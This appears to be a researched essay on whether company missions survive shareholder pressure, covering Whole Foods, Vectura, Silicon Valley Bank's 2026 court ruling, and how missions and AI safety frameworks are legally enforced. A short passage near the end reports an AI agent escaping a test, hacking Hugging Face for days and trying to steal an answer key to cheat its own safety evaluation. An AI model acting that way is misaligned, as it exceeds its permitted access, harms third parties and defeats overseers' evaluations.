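The price was 27% above the previous day's closing price and valued the company at $13.7 billion. Whole Foods also agreed to pay Amazon $400 million if its board withdrew its support or accepted a better offer. Jana sold all its shares after the announcement and made roughly $300 million in just over two months, according to *Former Whole Foods CEO says he didn’t want to sell to Amazon* (Smith, 2025).

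Mackey later said that he had not wanted to sell. In a 2025 podcast reported by Smith, he recalled Jana's representatives telling him that they would take over his board, fire him and put the company up for sale. He said that Whole Foods needed to lower its prices and that Jana would not have given it the time. This is one side's memory eight years later, and it differs from what he told employees on the day of the announcement, in a meeting transcribed in Whole Foods Market's *Schedule 14A* (2017): "We just hit the lottery, gang." He had good reason then to praise a deal that shareholders had not yet approved. But Segarra (2017) reported in *Whole Foods CEO Says ‘Greedy Bastard’ Investors Are Pushing For Sale* that he had called the investors who wanted a sale "greedy bastards" in an interview published just before the announcement. His later account of the pressure is therefore believable,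 even if he has embellished the dialogue.

The Whole Foods board had no legal duty to sell as soon as a buyer appeared, although Ries uses the company as his strongest example and says that boards today have a duty to liquidate "the second someone wants to buy". Whole Foods was a Texas corporation, and the Texas *Business Organizations Code* lets a director consider the long-term interests of the company and its shareholders, including the possibility that "continued independence" would serve them best. *Should You Consider Texas as Your Jurisdiction for a U. S. Corporation?*, by Frank, Kimball and Rowley, reports that Texas courts have not formally adopted Delaware's stricter review of company sales and apply the business judgment rule instead. Even in Delaware, the Revlon duty to get the best price would not have forced the board to start selling.

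The law therefore allowed the sale without requiring it. Ries is more convincing when he says that the company's governance left it defenseless. Holders of a majority of the shares could remove the whole board, and the directors could only try to persuade them not to. Jana would still have needed many other shareholders' support. Nobody knows whether it would have won, because the board never put the question to a vote.

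Amazon promised to keep Whole Foods' quality standards, and Mackey stayed as chief executive until 2022. He says customers got four rounds of price cuts in the first two years and hourly workers got a $15 minimum wage. He negotiated the deal, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but these are real benefits to people the mission was supposed to serve. Mackey warned employees at the 2017 meeting that the company's culture would inevitably change. Amazon has been Whole Foods' only shareholder since the sale, so the mission now depends on what Amazon wants.

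### The case for the investors

Many investors would say that the activists corrected poor management and that the mission was incidental. The evidence is strongest at Whole Foods. Texas Monthly reported that before Jana arrived, the company's sales at established stores had fallen for six quarters in a row, it had lost about 3% of its customer visits, and its share price had dropped from a high of $65 to around $30. Mackey admitted to employees that the company had sometimes looked after its staff "at the expense of our customers". Ries objects that Whole Foods made a profit in every quarter, but a profitable company can still be in serious decline. A shareholder who had watched the stock lose half its value was entitled to ask for new directors.

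Jana deserves little credit for repairing the business, though. It owned shares for only a few months and earned its profit from the sale. Mackey had already planned to cut $300 million of costs, and he told employees that pressure over quarterly earnings had "trapped" the company for two years. Amazon was attractive partly because its investors tolerated long-term spending. If Mackey was right, pressure from the stock market was part of the problem, and Whole Foods escaped it only by selling itself to Amazon.

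Etsy's investors also had a reasonable complaint, because by February 2016 its shares had lost more than 75% of their value since going public. But the Smith School's commentary attributed the fall largely to doubts about the business model, not to the company's social commitments. NextBillion's *Etsy made mistakes* (2017) made the same distinction after Etsy no longer had its certificate. The investors' complaint justifies much of what happened to Etsy's management, but it doesn't explain the loss of the certificate, since Etsy could have cut its costs and replaced its chief executive while also converting to a PBC.

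### Vectura and the tobacco company

Poor results can't explain Vectura's choice of buyer. The company made treatments for respiratory illnesses, including some that smoking causes or worsens. In 2021 two bidders competed for it: Carlyle, a private equity firm, and Philip Morris International, which makes Marlboro cigarettes. *Panel Statement 2021/16* (2021), from the Takeover Panel, which supervises British takeovers, records their offers.

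| Date in 2021 | Bidder | Price per share | Response of Vectura's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Carlyle | 136p | Recommended it |
| July 9 | Philip Morris | 150p | Switched to Philip Morris |
| August 6 | Carlyle | 155p | Switched back to Carlyle |
| August 8 | Philip Morris | 165p | Switched to Philip Morris on August 12 |

Vectura's board backed the highest bid each time, and what it said about other stakeholders' interests changed with the price. In *Increased Recommended Cash Offer* (2021), the directors noted uncertainty about how ownership by a tobacco company, Philip Morris International (PMI), would affect Vectura's wider stakeholders, and said that Carlyle might serve a number of them better. Six days later, Vectura (2021) announced that those stakeholders "could benefit from PMI's significant financial resources". The directors cited the "superior cash price" and their fiduciary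 duties. PMI was offering 10p a share more than Carlyle, or about 6.5%.

Personal greed is an unlikely explanation. The directors and one former director had pledged 587,662 shares to the Carlyle bid, so the extra 10p a share was worth less than £59,000 to them in total, excluding any share awards they had yet to receive.

British law made the board's choice much easier to defend, though it did not clearly require it. Section 172 of the Companies Act tells directors to consider groups other than shareholders too, so the board could have argued in good faith that a tobacco owner would damage the business. But shareholders who sell for cash have no stake in the business afterwards, so it is hard to explain to them why they should accept less money.

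The board could not have blocked the sale by itself. Philip Morris had switched to a takeover offer, which goes directly to shareholders, and needed just over 50% acceptance, according to The Pharma Letter's *Bidding war for Vectura sees Philip Morris set to prevail* (2021). Health groups therefore appealed to the shareholders. AARC's *Letter to Vectura Shareholders* (2021) challenged the board's reasons and raised ethical objections to the deal. The shareholders sold, and on September 16 Philip Morris International's *Recommended Final Cash Offer* (2021) confirmed that the offer had met all its conditions.

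Philip Morris, which had paid about £1.1 billion for Vectura, agreed in September 2024 to sell it to Molex, an electronics company, for £150 million upfront and up to £148 million later. Philip Morris blamed "unwarranted opposition" to its ownership, according to pharmaphorum's *Tobacco firm PMI divests Vectura at a loss after backlash*, and had already taken a $680 million accounting charge. Opposition may not explain the whole loss, since Vectura had warned during the bidding that its sales were growing more slowly than expected. The inhaler business survived as part of Molex's medical-devices unit (Molex, 2025). The critics were right that a tobacco company would be a poor owner, but Vectura's former shareholders lost nothing by ignoring them, because Philip Morris had paid them in cash three years before the sale to Molex.

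## What does the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank show?

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after its managers took large risks to raise short-term profits. The law did not require them to take these risks, and in August 2026 a federal judge ruled that several officers had breached their duties to the bank. Their decisions endangered its clients, and shareholders in its parent company also lost heavily, unlike Vectura's, who had left with cash. The officers' duties and the bank's mission both called for more caution, so the bank is a poor example of a legal duty to shareholders overriding a mission.

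### The bank and its parent

The bank's stated mission was to increase its clients' "probability of success". Most of the clients were technology and life-sciences companies, many of them start-ups that relied on venture capital. Start-ups keep this money in the bank to pay wages and rent, so the mission depended on the bank being able to return it.

Silicon Valley Bank, a California corporation, took the deposits and made the loans. Its owner, SVB Financial Group, was a Delaware corporation, and investors could buy shares only in this publicly traded parent. Delaware charters seldom include a promise to customers like the one in the bank's mission.

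The same people ran Silicon Valley Bank and its parent company. The FDIC, the government agency that insures bank deposits, later sued 17 of them and stated in its complaint that they held identical titles at both companies, according to the National Law Review. California or Delaware law may therefore govern a claim against one of them, depending on which job the claim concerns.

An officer of both a parent company and its subsidiary owes care and loyalty to both. In most corporate groups this causes little trouble, because the parent is the subsidiary's only shareholder and gains when it does well. Banks are different because most of their money comes from depositors. If a risky investment pays off, the profit goes to the parent's shareholders. If it loses more than the shareholders have put in, the rest of the loss falls on the depositors and on the FDIC, which guarantees each customer's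 deposits up to $250,000. A risk that is attractive to the parent can therefore be bad for the bank.

### How safe bonds became dangerous

The bank's deposits grew from roughly $50 billion in 2018 to almost $200 billion in 2021, according to *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust’s $1.71B Deposit*, Legge's analysis of the 2026 judgment, written for the financial-information company Octus. Interest rates were very low, the government had put huge sums into the economy during the pandemic, and venture capital funds were giving start-ups more cash than they could spend at once. More than 90% of the deposits were uninsured, mostly because a company's account can easily hold far more than the $250,000 insurance limit.

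The bank put most of the new money into long-term US government bonds and mortgage-backed securities. These carry very little risk of default, but their interest payments are fixed, so their market value falls when interest rates rise.

Suppose a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond with an interest rate of 1.5%. The bond pays $1.50 a year and returns the $100 at the end. If market rates then rise to 4%, an investor can get $4 a year by putting $100 into a new bond, so nobody will pay $100 for the old one. To price it, a buyer works out how much money, invested today at 4%, would grow into each future payment by the time it is due:

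Price = 1.5/1.04 + 1.5/1.04² + … + 1.5/1.04¹⁰ + 100/1.04¹⁰ ≈ 12.2 + 67.6 ≈ 80

The ten interest payments are worth about $12 and the final $100 is worth about $68. The bond has lost a fifth of its value, although the government will still make every payment on time.

The bank gets its full $100 back if it can hold the bond for ten years, but whether it can depends on its depositors. Suppose it bought the bond with $92 of deposits and $8 of its shareholders' money. If the depositors all withdraw their money now, the bank can sell the bond for only $80 and cannot repay them in full. If they stay but demand the market rate of 4%, the bank pays them $3.68 a year and collects $1.50. Silicon Valley Bank had close to $100 billion in bonds that yielded about 1.5% when market rates were around 4%. According to Legge, the judge in the later lawsuit noted that holding the portfolio would have cost at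 least $2 billion a year more than it earned.

Accounting rules kept most of this loss off the balance sheet. A bank records bonds at roughly what it paid for them if it says it will hold them to maturity, and at market value if it might sell them. At the end of 2022, held-to-maturity bonds made up 43% of the company's assets. Its published accounts still gave enough detail to show unrealized losses of about $15 billion, against shareholders' equity of $16 billion, so a careful reader could have worked out that the shareholders had almost nothing left at market prices.

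### Limits, hedges and bonuses

Silicon Valley Bank had an internal limit on how far its economic value of equity (EVE) could fall if interest rates jumped by a set amount, such as two percentage points. EVE is an estimate of what a bank's assets are worth minus what it owes. According to bankregblog's *FDIC Lays Out a Case Against Former SVB Officers and Directors*, when the bank broke the limit or came close, the treasurer's department had to propose a way to get back within it, and two committees had to review and approve the plan.

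The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of the failure says the company had broken its long-term limits on and off since 2017. The Fed was the main federal supervisor of both the bank and its parent, and a late-2021 report by its staff, described in *Additional Topics*, recorded a breach of the EVE limit. In April 2022 the company's managers responded to a breach by changing the model's assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank. The change addressed the breach on paper but did not alter the bank's bonds or depositors.

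Managers also removed hedges, which are contracts that pay the bank when interest rates rise and so offset part of the fall in the value of its bonds. Keeping a hedge costs money, so ending one early can make results look better for the next few quarters. The Federal Reserve concluded that managers responded to rising rates by protecting short-term profits instead of dealing with the underlying risk.

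Their pay gave them a reason to do so. Through 2022, senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and the return on the parent's shares, with no measure of risk. Daniel Beck, the chief financial officer, received his largest cash bonus, about $1.4 million, for 2021, when the bank bought billions of dollars of long-term bonds while over its limit. Law360's *Ex-SVB Exec Recounts Pressure For 'More Yield' At FDIC Trial* reports that the bank's former head of investments testified that he had felt pressure from Beck to buy riskier, higher-yielding assets. Law360's *SVB's CEO Was Paid Millions As Risk Rating Slid, Judge Told* reports that Gregory Becker, the chief executive, acknowledged in court that he had received multimillion-dollar payouts and sold nearly $30 million of stock while regulators downgraded the bank's risk management. None of this proves that managers made any particular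 decision for a bonus, but a manager who cut the risk would have reduced earnings without being rewarded for the lower risk.

Beck conceded at trial that the bank had taken sustained "excessive risks" by its own definition, according to Law360's *Ex-SVB Exec Concedes 'Excessive Risks' As FDIC Trial Opens*. The next day he defended its approach, saying the bank had consistently received satisfactory ratings from regulators, taken expert advice and taken steps to reduce its risks (Law360, *Ex-SVB Exec Defends Bank's Risk Appetite In FDIC Trial*). The claim about ratings is largely true. Supervisors gave the bank the top rating for liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals, as late as May 2021. The judge did not believe the claim about advice. She found that the officers had repeatedly gone against the recommendations of their outside advisers, BlackRock and Curinos, and inferred that the officers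 had hired the advisers to make their own decisions look legitimate.

### The dividend and the run

In December 2022 the bank paid its parent a $294 million dividend. The parent's shares had fallen from a peak of $755 in November 2021 to $230, and the judge found that the dividend's main purpose was to let the parent buy back some of its stock. Beck had written that "even a token buyback could be seen as a signal to the markets."

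The bank could hardly afford the dividend. The FDIC's expert estimated the bank's equity, its cushion against further losses, at $303 million, which was only slightly more than the dividend and less than 1% of the balance sheet. By the same measure, equity had been negative $790 million three months earlier. These estimates must account for the fall in the bonds' value, since the parent's published accounts still showed equity of about $16 billion.

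By then deposits were shrinking, because investors had become less willing to fund start-ups and start-ups were spending their cash. On March 8, 2023 the company announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Frightened clients withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion on March 10. Together those sums came to about 85% of the bank's deposits. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days in 2008. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on March 10, and the parent went bankrupt soon afterwards.

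The bank's mission of serving start-ups also made it vulnerable, because its clients received money at the same time, ran short at the same time and took advice from the same venture capital investors. According to the Federal Reserve, withdrawals were coordinated through this network of clients and investors and sped up by social media. A bank like this needs a larger safety margin than one with a wide mix of customers. Some start-ups faced missing their payrolls, and the bank could not have repaid them. They got their money back because the government invoked an emergency exception to the usual limit on deposit insurance and protected every depositor in full.

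### What the court decided

The parent had about $1.93 billion on deposit at the bank. The FDIC, the failed bank's receiver, refused to return it, and the parent sued in March 2024. A trust created in the parent's bankruptcy later took over the case. The FDIC replied that the parent owed the bank more than the bank owed the parent, because people working for the parent had mismanaged the bank. In 2025 the two sides agreed the FDIC would pay $1.71 billion, minus whatever it could prove the parent owed.

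The dispute over a bank account thus became a trial of the bank's management. *SVB, FDIC begin trial over $1.7 billion in deposits* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the FDIC argued executives had "gambled" with depositors' money, and that the trust answered that regulators were using hindsight to condemn reasonable decisions. Judge Beth Labson Freeman heard the case without a jury and ruled on August 28, 2026. She found that Beck, the treasurer Michael Kruse and the other members of a committee of officers that managed the bank's assets and debts had breached their duties of care and loyalty to the bank.

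| Decision | Loss to the bank |
|---|---|
| Buying an extra $32.7 billion of long-term bonds in the first nine months of 2021, while over the EVE limit | At least $4.52 billion |
| Keeping bonds after ending their hedges in July 2022 | About $636 million |
| Paying the dividend to the parent in December 2022 | $294 million |

The total is about $5.45 billion, more than three times what the trust was claiming, so the trust received nothing.

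The breach of care was continuing to buy such bonds while over the limit and without the required plan for reducing the risk, which an ordinarily prudent banker would not have done. Freeman's finding on loyalty bears more directly on the conflict between mission and profit. She held that the officers had "sacrificed the interests of the Bank and its depositors" to raise the parent's short-term income and share price, and that they gained personally through their pay. She could see no reason for them to recommend the dividend except to help the parent at the bank's expense.

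The parent was held responsible for its officers' conduct because it had left the bank with no management of its own. Courts usually presume that someone who works for both companies is acting for the subsidiary when managing its business. But the bank had no policies, committees, treasury department or officers independent of the parent, and Freeman concluded that the officers had acted "with their Holding Company hats tightly secured". She also held that the parent had helped them breach their duties. She wrote that the parent had chosen to run the bank this way and "must live with the consequences" (quoted in Stempel, 2026, *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*).

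Law360's *FDIC Says Excessive Risk Dooms SVB's $1.7B Claim* reports that the trust mainly blamed the losses on an "unprecedented" bank run. The trust also blamed the FDIC for selling the bonds at a loss. Freeman answered that the bonds had lost their value before the run began, and she accepted expert evidence that the bank would have had to sell some of them even without a run. This is convincing because the bond in the example above is worth $80 whether or not depositors ask for their money, and a run only affects when the bank has to recognize the loss.

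### Why the business judgment rule did not help

The officers could not use the business judgment rule, even though buying government bonds looks like the kind of decision it protects. Six months before the judgment, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting FDIC’s Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), Freeman held that California's version of the rule protects only directors. The state's statute refers to "a person who performs the duties of a director", and earlier courts applying California law had all refused to extend the rule to officers. The FDIC therefore had to prove only ordinary negligence, which is much easier to prove than gross negligence.

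The trust argued that California's highest court would probably follow Delaware, where it said a judge had recently applied the rule, or something like it, to officers. Freeman called this "a bridge too far". At trial the trust again argued for the rule, noting that directors had approved the disputed decisions. She replied that officers do not gain the directors' protection by involving them, and that the directors had never given them permission to exceed the risk limits. The claim of carelessness might have been harder to win against officers of a Delaware bank, but the rule would not have protected them against the finding of disloyalty.

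Freeman judged the directors less harshly but did not clear them. She found that they had not been grossly negligent in approving the dividend, which resumed a policy from before the pandemic and stayed within the company's limits on such payments. The FDIC could still recover the money, because the law allows a receiver to reverse a payment that leaves a company with unreasonably little. Freeman also found that the board's finance, risk and compensation committees had known about the repeated breaches and failed to challenge the managers. The compensation committee had encouraged the risk-taking by how it set pay. The Federal Reserve puts some of the blame on managers, whose updates to the full board did not properly highlight the bank's liquidity problems until November 2022.

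The trust won on the FDIC's accusation that the parent had "unclean hands", a defense that requires stronger proof of willful misconduct. Freeman found no willful act that "violates conscience". Legge adds that, for this defense, the FDIC chose not to argue that the misconduct caused the bank to fail. The judgment therefore establishes that the officers' breaches cost the bank more than $5 billion, but the Fed's review is a better source for the claim that those breaches caused the failure.

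The judgment stands unless an appeals court reverses it. In a related appeal, the trust argued that the FDIC had given up its right to set one debt against the other by not filing a claim in the parent's bankruptcy. The federal appeals court in New York rejected that argument, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Says FDIC Need Not File Claim To Save SVB Setoff*.

None of this makes an officer or director pay anything personally, but the FDIC's separate suit against Becker, Beck and 15 other former executives and directors could. The agency filed it in January 2025, alleging gross negligence, negligence and breaches of fiduciary duty, and called the dividend "grossly imprudent" (Claims Journal, 2025). Freeman's finding about the directors now makes that description harder to defend. Another judge, Noël Wise, refused to dismiss the suit in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-SVB Executives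 Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank’s Failure* (2025), and it was still pending when Freeman ruled. The 17 defendants were not parties to the trust's case, so Freeman's findings do not decide whether they are liable.

### Did shareholders' returns displace the mission?

There is good evidence that the bank's managers put profits ahead of its clients' safety. The Federal Reserve says the board "put short-run profits above effective risk management", and Freeman reached a similar view of the officers after hearing witnesses from both sides. The limit breaches, the canceled hedges and the dividend all favored the parent's reported earnings or its share price over the safety of deposits. Random incompetence would probably have produced some mistakes that favored safety over profits.

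The collapse does not show that the law's preference for shareholders was to blame. The bank's officers owed their duties to the bank, and Freeman held that they broke them by favoring the parent. The parent's directors were supposed to increase its long-term value, and a strategy that left it bankrupt did not do that. Shareholders are also suing. BLB&G's *Second Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in their class action, alleges that executives misled investors about the bank's risk controls and about the bonds it said it would hold to maturity. Those allegations are unproved, but nobody disputes that the shares fell.

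Still, shareholders who sold near the peak in November 2021 did very well out of the strategy, and Becker himself sold a great deal of stock. Because directors may choose their own time horizon, a board that concentrates on the next few quarters will seldom breach a duty until the risks become extreme. Company law did little to stop a compensation committee from paying the bank's managers to pursue short-term profit, though it did not push them toward it.

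### Did social causes distract the managers?

Some politicians gave the opposite explanation, that the bank cared too much about goals other than profit. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, said soon after the failure that the bank's concern with diversity and politics had diverted it from its core mission. This is possible in principle, because managers have limited time. A bank that neglected its treasury department to run social programs would deserve the criticism.

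The facts do not fit well with the theory that social commitments distracted the bank's managers from interest-rate risk. The losses came from government bonds and mortgage-backed securities bought for their yield, not from loans to favored causes. The managers were also paying attention to the bonds. They adjusted the risk model, ended the hedges and discussed how a share buyback would look to the market. None of the four main causes in the Federal Reserve's review concerns social goals, and Freeman explained the officers' motives by earnings, share prices and pay. Supporters of the theory would need evidence that a social commitment took the place of work on interest-rate risk, but they have mostly pointed to the commitments alone.

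### Mismanagement and weak supervision

The company's failure to strengthen its controls as fast as it grew explains more of what happened. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and one director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth. The company repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, and managers responded partly by making the assumptions less demanding. They did not test the bank's ability to borrow from the Fed's emergency lending facility in 2022, and in March 2023 the bank lacked the arrangements to borrow quickly. The Fed thinks better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly.

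This explanation is compatible with the first one, because poor controls allowed the managers to take too much risk and their pay made one kind of risk attractive. It also explains why the mission, the internal limits and the legal duty all failed together, since each depended on someone inside the company being willing to act on it.

Outside supervisors were supposed to act when the company did not. The Federal Reserve openly admits in its review that they failed, and an institution's criticism of itself deserves more weight than its criticism of others. When the company collapsed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar firms. Yet supervisors did not downgrade it between 2017 and August 2022, and they rated its handling of interest-rate risk satisfactory even though it had breached its limits for years. The review attributes the delays to a slow search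 for consensus, looser rules for banks of this size after a 2018 law, and a new team's reluctance to downgrade a company that had earned a good rating when it was smaller.

Rosengren and Comati, in *Failure of SVB Oversight*, put the main responsibility on the bank's managers but argue that supervisors should have stepped in while the bank was taking the risks. In their view, American supervision tends to wait until a bank has lost money. The risk was already in Silicon Valley Bank's portfolio by the end of 2021, when interest rates were still low and the bank's reported profits looked healthy. Supervisors then spent more than seven months preparing a formal agreement that would have required the company to fix its oversight and risk management, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

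## Who can enforce a published mission?

No one can sue a company just for failing to live up to its mission. A claimant has to bring another kind of claim, such as fraud, breach of contract or neglect of a director's duty. The shareholders who sued over Silicon Valley Bank's collapse, for example, alleged misleading statements about risk, not a failure in the bank's mission to increase clients' "probability of success". Many of these cases fail because missions are vague, or because the law lets only certain people sue. Regulators and state attorneys general have broader powers. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow their own published safety rules, and New York will do the same from January 2027.

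### Investors and puffery

An investor who sues a company for securities fraud must show that it knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement. The investor must also have relied on the statement in buying or selling shares and lost money as a result. A statement is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Courts dismiss vague self-praise as "puffery" that no reasonable investor would rely on, so it cannot support a claim even if untrue. "We put customers first" is usually puffery, while "we test every batch for listeria" is a checkable factual claim. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York called a health insurer's statements about its integrity and compliance "a textbook example of puffery".

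The investment bank Goldman Sachs spent more than a decade defending such statements. It had told investors that its "clients' interests always come first" and that integrity was at the heart of its business. Its annual report described "extensive procedures and controls" for dealing with conflicts of interest. In 2010 the US securities regulator accused Goldman of selling clients a mortgage investment without telling them that a hedge fund betting against it had helped choose its contents. Goldman paid $550 million. Shareholders claimed that the news had exposed the earlier statements as false and had cost them $13 billion, according to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represents investors.

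The main dispute was whether the shareholders could sue as a group. Few investors can prove that they read a particular sentence and bought shares because of it. Courts therefore presume that people who buy at the market price rely on the public statements that affect it, which allows thousands of investors to sue together. The company can defeat the presumption by proving that its statements had no effect on the price. Goldman's shareholders argued that its statements had kept an inflated price from falling, not that they had pushed it up. They argued that the drop after the bad news showed how large this effect had been.

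In 2021 the Supreme Court warned that this reasoning is weak when the statement is vague and the bad news is specific. In its example, if a company says it has faith in its business model and later reports poor quarterly earnings, the fall in its shares may have nothing to do with the earlier statement. Two years later the appeals court in New York found this mismatch in Goldman's case and concluded that the bank's generic statements had not affected its share price, as Gibson Dunn's *Second Circuit Decertifies Investor Class in Long-Running Class Certification Dispute* (2023) explains. The court ordered the trial judge to break up the group of investors. An investor would now have to sue alone and prove they relied on the statements, which is rarely worth the cost. Sullivan & Cromwell (2023), Goldman's lawyers, called the decision an important roadmap for companies facing similar suits.

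The judges did not decide whether Goldman had put its clients first. Under their ruling, a company takes less legal risk by publishing a lofty mission than by making a precise promise, although the precise promise is more useful to investors. Fraud law also does not protect investors when a company announces that it is dropping its mission, because the company has deceived nobody. An investor who preferred the old mission can only sell the shares.

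### Directors who fail to monitor

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to oversee the company. They normally bring a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and the company receives any money. The shareholder must first persuade the court that the board can't be trusted to decide whether to sue. The duty of oversight comes from a 1996 Delaware case about Caremark, a health-care company. The judge called it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on, as quoted in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* (2019). Directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to set up a monitoring system or by setting one up and deliberately ignoring it.

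*Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell, showed that a shareholder's claim could at least survive a motion to dismiss. A listeria outbreak in 2015 killed three people, and the recall of all Blue Bell's products brought the company close to bankruptcy, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). Blue Bell had complied with some food-safety regulations, and its managers gave the board reports on operations, but the managers chose whether those reports mentioned food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court held that the board needed its own system for monitoring food safety, rather than leaving this to the managers, because the issue was "essential and mission critical", as JD Supra recounts.

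The judges used "mission critical" to describe a compliance issue on which the whole business depends, such as food safety at Blue Bell, rather than the company's stated mission. The oversight duty therefore supports a mission only where the mission overlaps with a legal requirement central to the business. If Blue Bell had also promised to bring joy to small towns, its directors would not have had to monitor whether it kept that promise.

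The Blue Bell case was the first oversight claim to go to trial. The trial began in February 2026 and ended in late March. Jack Marchand, the shareholder who brought the case, had died in 2022, and his estate took over. Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) reports that a committee of the company's board investigated the outbreak, decided to pursue the claims itself and then handed them back to the estate in 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), the directors' testimony about how the company monitored warning signs drew some skepticism from the court, but a ruling in their favor was still highly probable.

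Several companies have settled instead. A suit accusing directors of the drug distributor Cencora of ignoring suspiciously large opioid shipments settled for $111 million, and one over the aftermath of Meta's Cambridge Analytica data scandal settled for $190 million. Other suits still fail early. In August 2026, Boeing won dismissal of a suit over the safety problems that led to a door plug blowing out of an Alaska Airlines plane, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*. Delaware has also passed a law limiting investors' access to internal documents, which they usually need to show what directors knew.

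### Employees and "Don't be evil"

An employee can try to enforce a mission as part of an employment contract. Paul Duke, Sophie Waldman and Rebecca Rivers, software engineers at Google, tried this after the company fired them in November 2019. They had belonged to a group protesting Google's cloud-computing business with US immigration authorities. Google's code of conduct told employees "don't be evil" and encouraged them to speak up about anything that seemed wrong. In November 2021 the three engineers sued in California, claiming that Google had broken their contracts by firing them for following the code.

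Google's explanation was that the workers had looked at information outside the scope of their jobs, according to ABA Journal's *Google violated its 'don't be evil' code*. The workers replied that every Google employee could see it. No court resolved this dispute or decided whether the motto was a term of their contracts. Dave and Love reported for Reuters that the workers settled with Google on undisclosed terms and that the California suit also ended.

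The contract claim would have been hard to win. Employers in California can normally dismiss people for any lawful reason, and a judge would have needed a way to decide what counts as evil. The engineers also had a separate case that did not depend on the motto, in which the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, accused Google of questioning and firing workers to discourage organizing, which federal law protects. Google denied wrongdoing, and the settlement ended that case too. Because the terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether, or how much, the motto affected the result.

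### Consumers and regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. To prove deception, it must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices, but not that the company intended to deceive them. Only the FTC can enforce this federal ban, but most states have similar laws, which their attorneys general enforce and which often let consumers sue too. Puffery is a defense here as well. A company that calls its AI "built for humanity" has probably promised nothing, but one that says it runs a particular test before every release can be liable for skipping it. The FTC has long held companies to specific promises in their privacy policies on the same basis.

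AI developers' safety claims are now getting the same attention. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency was seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June.

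A group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August, after one of its AI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), the intrusion lasted several days, and the agent was trying to steal an answer key so it could cheat on its own safety evaluation. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that the attorneys general accused OpenAI of running the test without its normal safeguards against high-risk cyber activity. They also said OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

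Officials use subpoenas and letters to request information, which does not establish that a company deceived anyone. The authorities would need to show that a particular safety claim was misleading. An alarming incident is not enough by itself, since a company can describe its precautions accurately and still have an accident. Enforcement of consumer law also depends heavily on officials' priorities. An attorney general can investigate one company and ignore another, and the people who believed the promise can't force either decision.

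### Charitable purposes

Charities have much less freedom than companies to change their missions, because a charity's purposes bind its directors. Federal tax law also requires most charities to commit in their founding documents to an exempt purpose, such as science, education or the relief of poverty. A charity that wants stronger protection for its mission can write a detailed version of it, along with a list of values, into its bylaws. According to Nonprofit Law Blog, the charity's directors must then consider those values when deciding what is best for the organization.

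The state attorney general is usually the main enforcer of a charity's mission, because a charity exists to benefit the public and no single beneficiary can represent everyone. The attorney general must show that the directors diverted the charity's assets from their purpose or otherwise neglected their duties. A court can then block a transaction, remove directors or order them to return money. In practice, directors seldom pay anything personally unless they enriched themselves or did something egregious.

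Donors often have less power than they expect. A gift belongs to the charity once it is made, so a donor usually can't sue unless the gift came with enforceable conditions or state law makes an exception. Elon Musk faced these limits when he sued OpenAI over his early donations. In California, a charity's own directors and officers may also sue, and the attorney general can authorize someone else to do so. These restrictions protect charities from lawsuits by people who dislike their decisions, but a serious complaint may not be pursued if the attorney general declines to act.

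An ordinary company's mission does not create a charitable purpose, even if it sounds generous. Charity law matters to AI mainly because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In May 2026, Republican attorneys general wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, to demand answers about its nonprofit status.

### Laws that make a safety framework binding

AI developers first published safety frameworks voluntarily. They did not have to follow these frameworks, which were therefore legally not much different from mission statements. California changed this with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025 and effective January 1, 2026. It applies mainly to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

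Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages models it uses only internally. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework.

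If the company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, without having to show that anyone relied on the framework, bought shares because of it or suffered any harm. The obstacles that defeated Goldman's shareholders therefore don't apply, at least when a promise is specific enough to be broken.

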